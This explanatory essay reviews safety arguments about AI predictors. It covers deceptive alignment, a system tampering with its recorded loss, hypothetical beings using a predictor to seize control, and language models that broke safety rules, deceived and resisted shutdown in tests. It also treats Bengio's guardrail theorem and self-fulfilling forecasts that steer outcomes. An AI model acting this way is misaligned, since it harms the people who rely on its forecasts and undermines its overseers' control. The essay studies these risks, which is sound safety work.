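This argument seems quite strong for a predictor that learns from settled data and contains a planner whose goal is accuracy. It is weaker for the newspaper's AI if that AI keeps learning from live outcomes. The smaller model ignores everything after the answer comes out, so it would fail to explain why alarming forecasts so often turn out right, and the planner would then have evidence for the larger model. The argument also doesn't cover a planner that already has some other aim and is waiting to pursue it. Cohen and Hutter separately reject the case for deceptive alignment.

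Cohen and Hutter also reject an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which the aims belong to beings described by one of the predictor's hypotheses. A predictor considers many explanations for its data, and one might be that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting it. The broadcasts have been accurate so far, but at a moment that suits them the beings will insert errors that help them take control of our world. Christiano thinks this is possible but not likely. Cohen and Hutter point out that the beings would have to pick our world at random from all the worlds worth controlling. In a rival explanation, the data could come directly from a world picked in the same way. This explanation makes the same predictions without the beings, so it is simpler and gets more weight.

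### Caring about the recorded loss

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised the case of a system that aims to minimize the loss that the computer records. Accurate answers are normally the only way to get a low loss, so this system would look like an excellent predictor. But if it found a way to change the record, it would do that instead of answering accurately.

Only Byrnes's reply applies to memory faults. Backpropagation computes a neural network's gradients from the formula for the intended loss, not from the recorded value, so it wouldn't lead training towards a corrupted record.

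This is a good reason to expect that training won't build up tampering step by step. But training wouldn't eliminate a system that already cares about the record, because the recorded and intended losses are equal until it tampers. Whether such a system would appear again depends on whether it is simple. Byrnes sees a race in which designers would need to make the system unwilling to tamper before it became able to, and he wishes he had better ideas for avoiding that race.

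### Separating facts from people's claims

A predictor might also pick up aims from the people whose writing it learns to predict. If someone asks it how an ambitious executive would run a company, an accurate answer will include long-term plans. *AI Safety* suggests that imitating human drives could explain some odd behaviour in current systems, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AIs. Language models have shown deception and resistance to shutdown in tests, but developers had usually trained those models with reinforcement learning too, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of training on prediction alone.

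In July 2026, LawZero published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical argument that addresses both borrowed aims and aims that arise by accident. The argument starts with the training data. Under what the paper calls epistemic contextualisation, the data presents only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements as facts, and everything else as something that somebody said. The Predictor therefore has to explain text that expresses a goal, and training doesn't reward it for writing similar text.

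Most of what people know comes from claims, so the Predictor also has to learn when claims are true. When a record reports that someone asserted X, training includes "X is true" among the Predictor's possible explanations for the assertion. Suppose a thousand websites in ten languages warn that a certain mushroom is poisonous. A single fact about the mushroom explains all the warnings, whereas explaining them by their authors' habits would require a separate explanation for each warning. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour the fact because it compresses the data better.

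The paper presents this as a premise to test. If the Predictor learned that "X is true" meant "respectable people say X", its answers would drift back towards imitation. The paper suggests checking for this with paraphrases, translations and contradictions, and with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask what is true or what somebody would say. It also proposes not starting from an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate. It states requirements for contextualisation but gives no finished algorithm.

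### A target with no stake in the outcome

The training target is the set of beliefs that an ideal reasoner would hold after reading the data:

Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ)

P₀ is the prior, and Dₙ is the fixed set of n records. A loss J measures how far a predictor Q is from the target Pₙ. J(Q) is zero if Q gives the same probabilities as Pₙ for every question, and positive otherwise. The target may be wrong if the data is poor, but it has no policy about what to report. It can give weight to theories that involve malicious agents without itself being a malicious agent.

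The rule of consequence invariance keeps the effects of released predictions out of this process. It also forbids developers to choose between saved versions of the network based on their performance after release. Developers can add such results to the dataset only for a later training run. A series of runs could then resemble the retraining in the election example. However, the Predictor has to treat each released forecast as a cause, so a later version could learn the forecast's effects as well as how often candidates won.

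If several forecasts would each come true, the Scaffold picks one by rules that people can audit. In the bank example, it could publish 5 per cent rather than 99 because the predicted harm is lower.

The paper also gives a mathematical version of consequence invariance. For any relabelling of the future that leaves the past unchanged and exchanges only futures with the same prior probability, training must treat a predictor and its relabelled version the same way.

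A hypothetical counter starts at zero and moves one step right or left at a time. People react to the predictor's forecasts in such a way that the counter moves right with whatever probability the predictor announces, provided it is between 25 and 75 per cent. A predictor could drive the counter to +10 by announcing 75 per cent whenever it is below 10 and 25 per cent whenever it is above. These forecasts are all self-fulfilling, so requiring accuracy doesn't rule them out. Exchanging left and right turns this predictor into one that drives the counter to −10. A consequence-invariant predictor has to stay the same under the exchange, so it can't drive the counter to either number.

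The predictor could still drive the counter to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries of this kind the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse. They prove that Pₙ is invariant, but a half-trained network will make errors that break the symmetry. They require only that the training process be invariant, and they admit that this would be hard to check from outside.

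### The theorem

If training reached zero loss, the Predictor would match Pₙ exactly. Real training stops earlier, so the theorem covers the imperfect predictors that training produces before that point.

Designers first choose a harmful event H, such as the AI escaping human control. The guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by at least a set threshold, compared with giving no answer. If H has probability p, its log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a rise of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds. A predictor counts as dangerous if all its released answers together would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit the designers set.

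The proof groups predictors into bands with nearly equal loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are still random. Let C be the most that training can multiply this fraction within a band. At any step of training:

P(dangerous) = Σ P(band) × P(dangerous | band) ≤ Σ P(band) × C × R = C × R

The last step follows because the probabilities of the bands add up to one. If R were one in a billion and training could multiply it by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the theorem would guarantee nothing. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is only algebra once the limit C is assumed. Whether the Predictor is safe depends on the sizes of R and C, and nobody can currently compute either.

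### Are dangerous predictors rare to begin with?

In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. His reason was that serious harm needs many coordinated mistakes. In his example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 healthy users, or 10,000 in all, to seriously harm them. If each mistake had a 1 per cent chance and the mistakes were independent, the chance of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

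Bengio and colleagues say that this figure is illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small because it assumes independence, which an inner optimiser would violate. A single inner optimiser that underestimates harm whenever this serves its aim could produce all 10,000 mistakes. If one predictor in a million in some band contained such an optimiser, R would be at least one in a million.

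The theorem requires dangerous predictors to be rare in every band, including among the extremely few random networks that predict well. Almost every random network is harmless, but only because it predicts nothing well. Hubinger's claim is about networks that do predict well. If good predictors need planning machinery anyway, dangerous ones may not be much rarer than harmless ones. Developers can't check this by sampling random networks, because they would almost never draw one with a low loss.

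An appendix gives a more detailed bound for the fraction of dangerous predictors in one band:

ln(fraction) ≤ K + K₀ + ln N − dΨ

N is the number of patterns of mistakes that would cause the harm. K₀ measures how far the random starting networks already lean towards dangerous ones, and K measures how well the features visible to training, such as gradient size, happen to pick them out. The dimension d is roughly the number of possible questions, and Ψ measures how strongly each dimension counts against the harmful pattern. Since d is astronomically large, the last term should dominate unless Ψ is tiny. According to the appendix, Ψ can become tiny if the harmful mistakes lie in directions where the loss barely changes and there are many networks. A real network also has far fewer parameters than there are possible questions, so its answers can't all vary independently.

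The case for a small C is that training receives no signal about which predictors are dangerous, so it could favour them only by accident. This resembles Byrnes's point about rewards, and Hubinger's reply applies here too. If training favours simple networks and dangerous ones are simple, it could favour dangerous ones without any signal about harm. Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether gradients and similar features can predict which networks belong to a stand-in for the dangerous group. They also suggest searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but the claim would remain unproven if the search found none.

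Even an ideal predictor would need a guardrail that works over time. If the guardrail allows any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by less than 0.02, it will allow 1,000 answers that each raise them by 0.01. If these effects add up, the log-odds rise by 10 and the odds grow by a factor of about 22,000, for example from one in a million to about 2 per cent. The safety argument assumes that the effects don't add up like this, and a developer would have to check that assumption for each use. The theorem measures danger by Pₙ, so a hazard that the data doesn't reveal would not count. It also assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the result.

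### What the Predictor knows and what others build with it

A Predictor might contain knowledge that it can't or doesn't express. Researchers call getting a model to report this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". The design has the Predictor break its reasoning into statements and give each a probability, so an explanation that doesn't support the answer should raise the loss. Bengio and colleagues accept that some knowledge may never appear in words. For that case, they rely on the theorem, arguing that a hidden optimiser would still need a rare pattern of coordinated mistakes to do serious harm.

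The theorem covers a single Predictor behind its guardrail, but not interacting Predictors or agents that developers build around a Predictor. Training the Predictor on such an agent's results would break the rule against learning from consequences.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, which critiques Bengio and colleagues' earlier harm bound and the wider proposal, focuses on this gap. It argues that the guarantee holds only while nobody puts the predictor inside an agent, and that preventing that is a matter of governance. The objection leaves the 2026 theorem intact but limits its practical value, because many customers want agents.

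Wiblin (2026), introducing a podcast interview recorded that April, reported that Bengio believes the same honest predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. He also reported that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice. The paper published that July leaves safety cases for such agents to future work.

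## When steering the data does harm and when it does not

A predictor can do harm even if it has no aims, and not all steering of its data is harmful. Five questions help distinguish the harmful cases from the harmless ones. It helps to ask them in order, because a reassuring answer to an early question can make the later ones unnecessary.

### Can the outputs reach the data at all?

A predictor that learns only from a fixed archive of old text can't steer its training data, however it works inside.

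A short-video app is the opposite case. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, study a Chinese platform whose recommender shows a typical user about 400 videos a day. The user watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more, and the recommender learns from these reactions. It gets no reaction to a video it didn't show, so its choices determine most of what it learns about each person.

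It is harder to say whether election forecasts do harm. *Projecting confidence* reports, from two experiments, that forecasts can lower voting when they make a race look one-sided. The evidence was limited in the first experiment, where participants only reported whether they would vote. The second used an economic game in which, according to Pew Research Center, 1,171 participants faced incentives designed to resemble those of real voters. *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) quotes a researcher from another team, who found no effect on voting intentions. Neither result is based on turnout in a real election.

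Prediction markets, where people trade on future events, raise the same difficulty. The public sees market prices alongside polls and news, and *Price as Focal Point* (2026) concludes that researchers can't yet separate the effect of the prices from the effect of everything else.

### Is there more than one self-fulfilling prediction?

If a forecast affects its outcome, it matters whether people's reactions make the forecast more or less accurate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a route that is predicted to be the fastest and then becomes congested because so many drivers take it.

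Suppose the time to cross a bridge is 45 minutes minus half the published forecast, since a shorter forecast attracts more drivers. A forecast of 20 minutes leads to a crossing of 35, and a forecast of 40 leads to a crossing of 25. Only a forecast of 30 comes true. Whenever the outcome falls smoothly as the forecast rises, there is only one accurate forecast, so an accurate predictor cannot choose between outcomes.

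In a bank run, by contrast, either an alarming forecast or a calm one would come true. An election forecast could defeat or fulfil itself. *Price as Focal Point* predicts that a forecast will defeat itself when the favourite's supporters think victory is certain and stay at home. A forecast could fulfil itself if people take a rising price as a sign that a candidate has become viable, and then give money or time.

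Having only one self-fulfilling forecast is less reassuring if training rewards the best score, because a forecast that won't come true can score better. In the earlier election example, a forecast of zero scored better than the only self-fulfilling one.

### What selects among them?

Suppose a bank run costs depositors 100 and no run costs them nothing. The forecast of 99 per cent then has an expected cost of 99, and the forecast of 5 per cent has an expected cost of 5. Which one the newspaper publishes depends on how something selects it:

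| What selects the forecast | Published forecast | Expected cost to depositors |
|---|---|---|
| Best expected log score | 99% | 99 |
| Retraining that starts from 50% | 99% | 99 |
| Retraining that starts from 40% | 5% | 5 |
| A central bank that wants to prevent runs | 5% | 5 |
| An investor who has bet against the bank | 99% | 99 |

A predictor that selects by score improves its expected log loss by about 0.14 when it announces the run, and depositors lose another 94. The predictor's gain would be the same if the run cost them a million instead of 100, because the log score doesn't depend on depositors' losses. Raising the stakes therefore doesn't make the predictor less likely to announce the run.

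When the training method doesn't compare scores, the forecast a network settles on depends on where it starts, and that depends partly on the learner's bias towards simple answers. A network trained on decades of quiet banking will probably start with a low forecast and settle on 5 per cent, while one trained on a financial crisis might start high and settle on 99. The low forecast is good for depositors, but the network reaches it only because its training data happened to come from a calm period.

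An agent can choose between outcomes based on their value, which is an improvement only if its goal is good. The investor in the table also has a goal. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that firms with enough influence over how people respond can use predictive models to steer them towards more profitable outcomes.

### Does the predictable outcome match what people want?

In a reversed version of the bank example, the chance of a run is 1 per cent after any forecast of 20 per cent or less, and 95 per cent after any forecast of 80 per cent or more. Calm is now the more predictable outcome. A forecast of 1 per cent has an expected log loss of 0.056, compared with 0.199 for a forecast of 95 per cent, so a predictor that selects by score outputs 1 per cent. The expected cost to depositors is then 1, compared with 95 under the higher forecast.

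The predictor, its scoring rule and its training are the same as before. It still picks whichever forecast makes the world easiest to predict, but this time depositors would have picked the same one. Nobody could tell the harmful case from the harmless one by examining the predictor alone.

A predictor's accuracy record doesn't distinguish harmful steering from harmless steering. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with late-stage cancer. It decides to treat only those with the best predicted survival. The predictor correctly learns that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But these patients needed the radiotherapy, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

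Suppose, for illustration, that half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60 per cent of them survive six months with or without treatment. Of the other patients, 40 per cent survive with treatment and 20 per cent without it. Overall survival was 50 per cent when the hospital treated everyone and falls to 40 per cent under the new policy.

Doctors often judge such a predictor by its AUC, the chance that it gives a patient who survived a better forecast than a patient who died, with ties counting as half. Here withdrawing the treatment raises the AUC from 0.60 to 0.71, because it widens the gap between the two groups. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simulations, a harmful policy could likewise raise the AUC by more than 0.1, without any extreme assumptions about the treatment. The simulations don't show how often hospitals have adopted such policies.

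A useful predictor can look worse after doctors start using it. If they give cholesterol-lowering drugs to the patients with the highest predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients have one, which can lower the AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that, in their setting, a predictor can't have helped if its predicted probabilities match the outcomes both before and after doctors adopt it, because the same forecasts can match both sets of outcomes only if the outcomes haven't changed.

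Testing a predictor on its current users can also mislead. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case in which an app's current users come to behave as it predicts while the wider population does the opposite. The developer would see good results until new people joined.

### Does the effect fade or build up?

A mistaken forecast does less damage if its effects die out. In the election example, retraining shrinks a 10-point error to less than 1 point in three rounds.

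In the middle of the bank curve, small errors grow with each round instead. Revising a forecast also doesn't always undo its effects. If a bank fails today, a more reassuring figure in tomorrow's newspaper won't reopen it.

Most of the measurements come from recommender systems, and a large recent study is fairly reassuring. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment on about 8.6 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept an unchanged recommender while the other received every improvement Netflix released. Viewing should have become more concentrated in the second group if better predictions came from pushing everyone towards the same few hits.

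Both the recommendations and what people played became slightly less concentrated on a few titles. The researchers measured concentration by squaring each title's share and adding up the squares, which gives 0.5 for two equally popular titles and 0.1 for ten. This index fell by 5.7 per cent for recommendations and 1.2 per cent for what people played. Hours of viewing rose by 0.37 per cent, and the number of different titles each person played rose by 1.2 per cent.

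All the researchers worked for Netflix, and more viewing doesn't necessarily mean people are better off. The experiment compared two versions of a mature recommender, so it can't show how two decades of recommendations have changed what people like. But it is evidence against the idea that improving a recommender always narrows what people watch.

Luo and colleagues measured a less welcome effect. In spring 2022 their platform tried to get people to sleep more. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and time for bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender slightly boosted these videos for a random 10 per cent of users, and it stopped boosting them for each user once one had appeared in their feed.

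In a sample of 200,000 users, 18 per cent of the group with the boost received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. During the campaign week, the boost raised late-night use by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked. The reminders drew reactions that the recommender would not otherwise have recorded, and it then recommended more such videos. The experiment randomised the boost but not the recommender's later learning, so the evidence that use increased is stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

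Neither experiment provides much evidence about what happens over years. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) finds that studies often have conflicting results on whether recommenders narrow people's choices. Field experiments tend to be short, while simulations can run for as long as researchers like but depend on the assumptions built into them. The paper also reviews work in which small initial biases grew into large imbalances as users and algorithms adapted to each other.

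### Changing the data on purpose

The sleep reminders worked as exploration, which means trying an uncertain option to learn from the result. A related practice, active learning, lets a system choose which examples to learn from. Both deliberately change the data distribution and can improve later predictions. A predictor that steers its data also changes the distribution, but for a different purpose.

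Suppose the designers of a video app know that half its viewers finish video A. Video B is new, and they think it equally likely that 20 or 70 per cent of viewers will finish it. Showing 1,000 people B instead of A would lose 50 finished views on average. But if B turns out to be better, showing it to the next 100,000 people gains 20,000, so the expected gain is 10,000. An agent that wants people to enjoy what they watch should try B.

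Now suppose that a predictor controls which video people see, and that training rewards it for accurately forecasting whether they finish. It does best by showing a video whose outcome is easy to forecast, such as a video C that only 2 per cent of people finish. The expected Brier loss is about 0.02 for C and 0.25 for A, so the predictor would fill the app with videos that nearly everyone abandons. An agent that explores would instead seek out questions it can't yet answer.

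Sometimes the agent and the predictor could make the same change. A government could openly move savings from fragile banks to a few huge ones by arranging mergers, and it would weigh the safety of deposits against the loss of competition. If the added safety were worth 20 and the lost competition 30, it would leave the banks alone. The newspaper's AI could cause the same move with an exaggerated warning. Its score has no term for competition, so its score would improve even when the move did more harm than good.

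How the predictor makes the change also matters. Voters and officials can argue about a merger because they know somebody decided on it, but people who read a forecast take it as information and have no reason to look for a decision behind it. A government that believed the exaggerated warning would also plan badly, because it would be relying on a false probability.

The agent's goal still has to be right. The video platform's recommender ranks videos by predicted viewing time, likes and shares, weighted to reflect the company's business goals. It used what it learned from the sleep reminders to serve those goals. Exploration made it better at keeping viewers awake, even though the campaign's designers wanted viewers to go to bed.

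### Drawing the incentive as a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to try to define more exactly when a system has a reason to influence something. In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects, and special markers show the system's decision and its reward.

Their main example is a recommender that earns a reward for clicks. In the diagram, the posts it shows affect the reader's clicks both directly and through the reader's later opinions. The reader's original opinions also affect the later ones, as well as the recommender's model of the reader, which affects the posts.

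The recommender has an instrumental control incentive over the reader's later opinions if its choice of posts can change its reward by way of those opinions. To test for this, keep the posts that the reader actually sees, but replace the later opinions with the ones that some other posts d would have produced. Let U be the clicks and X the opinions. The incentive exists if, under every optimal way of choosing posts:

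E[clicks with X as d would have made it] ≠ E[U]

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward. The reader's later opinions meet this condition because they lie on a path from the posts to clicks. The reader's original opinions don't meet it, because no arrow leads to them from the posts, although the recommender would benefit if it could change them.

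Their remedy is to train a separate model of the reader's original preferences and reward the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts. Changing the reader's mind then brings the recommender no reward, because the reward no longer depends on the reader's later opinions. The model has to predict how the reader would respond to each post if it were offered alone. If the model also learned how earlier posts change opinions, the incentive to change the reader's mind would return.

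The diagram shows only that an incentive can exist, not how strong it is, and designers have to know which variables affect which to draw it. It also leaves out side effects. A recommender with no incentive to change opinions may change them anyway.

### Ignoring one route of influence

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends this remedy to multi-step decisions. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Political opinions are an example, because few people would trust a company to specify the right ones. The designers therefore calculate the reward as if the agent's actions had no effect on people's opinions, rather than rewarding some opinions or penalising others.

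Suppose a recommender can show a reader either inflammatory posts or calm ones for two weeks. In the first week, the reader would click on 30 per cent of inflammatory posts or 35 per cent of calm ones. The inflammatory posts would change the reader's views, so in the second week the reader would click on 60 per cent of them, while calm posts would still get 35 per cent. The two-week totals are 90 for inflammatory posts and 70 for calm ones, so ordinary training favours the inflammatory posts. The path-specific objective calculates the second week's clicks as if the reader's views had not changed. Inflammatory posts then score 60 against 70 for calm ones, so the recommender shows calm ones.

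This differs from rewarding the recommender for keeping readers' opinions fixed, which would give it a reason to stop them from changing their minds. If a reader's views change for some other reason, the recommender can respond to the new ones.

The designers have to estimate how opinions would have developed without the recommender's influence. They can simulate a default recommender that they trust, write a rule for how opinions normally drift, or assume that opinions stay as they are. Experiments alone can't identify the effect they need over more than one step, so they also need a simulation or further assumptions.

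Farquhar and colleagues tested all three methods in Krueger's simulated news site, treating users' interests as delicate. Across 100 runs, each method slowed the drift in interests with little loss of accuracy. But interests drifted somewhat even when the recommender chose articles at random, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.

Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate part of the world is also stable, meaning that actions not chosen to change it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political opinions may be fairly stable, since people already hear from many sides trying to persuade them. Depositors near the middle of the bank curve are not stable, because a forecast that is slightly too high can start a run whether it is too high by accident or because the predictor chose it to improve its score.

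### Is it enough that no deceptive system makes the choice?

Hubinger has said he isn't very concerned about self-fulfilling predictions if the selection among them is non-adversarial, meaning that no deceptively aligned system is making it. *Predictors as Agents* originally argued for more concern, because the set of self-fulfilling predictions in a complex world is probably very large, and searching a large set for the best score can turn up something extreme.

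Suppose a question has 1,000 self-fulfilling answers, and one of them is disastrous. If the training method picks among them roughly at random, the chance of disaster is about 0.1 per cent. If the disastrous answer also has the best score, a predictor that searches for the best-scoring answer will give it every time. A disastrous answer could plausibly score best, because a disaster can leave a world that is very simple to predict.

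Hubinger's position assumes that the selection among self-fulfilling answers is unrelated to harm and that most of these answers are ordinary. The opposing view assumes that something compares the answers' scores and that the predictor is capable enough to find unusual answers. *Predictors as Agents* later withdrew its claim about searching, which supports Hubinger's position for supervised training, but not for policy-gradient training on live outcomes or for a company that keeps whichever version of its predictor scores best.

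"Non-adversarial" predictors can also do harm. A predictor that announces the bank run to improve its score isn't deceiving anyone or waiting for an opportunity, but depositors still lose 99. Even random selection becomes dangerous if people rely on it often enough. Over 1,000 separate questions like the one above, the chance of at least one disastrous answer is about 63 per cent. Hubinger's lack of concern seems reasonable where outcomes are stable and most possible answers are harmless, but not in cases like the bank run.

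The original essay also argued that a predictor inside an agent could lead the agent towards outcomes that are easy to predict but worth less to the agent, so designers couldn't count on combining any accurate predictor with any goal. The retraction weakens this argument where nothing compares scores, but the agent still depends on which forecasts the predictor reports. A central bank could choose the calm forecast over the alarming one only if it knew that either would come true once issued. If the predictor reports only the 99 per cent figure, the central bank may prepare for a run that a different forecast would have prevented.
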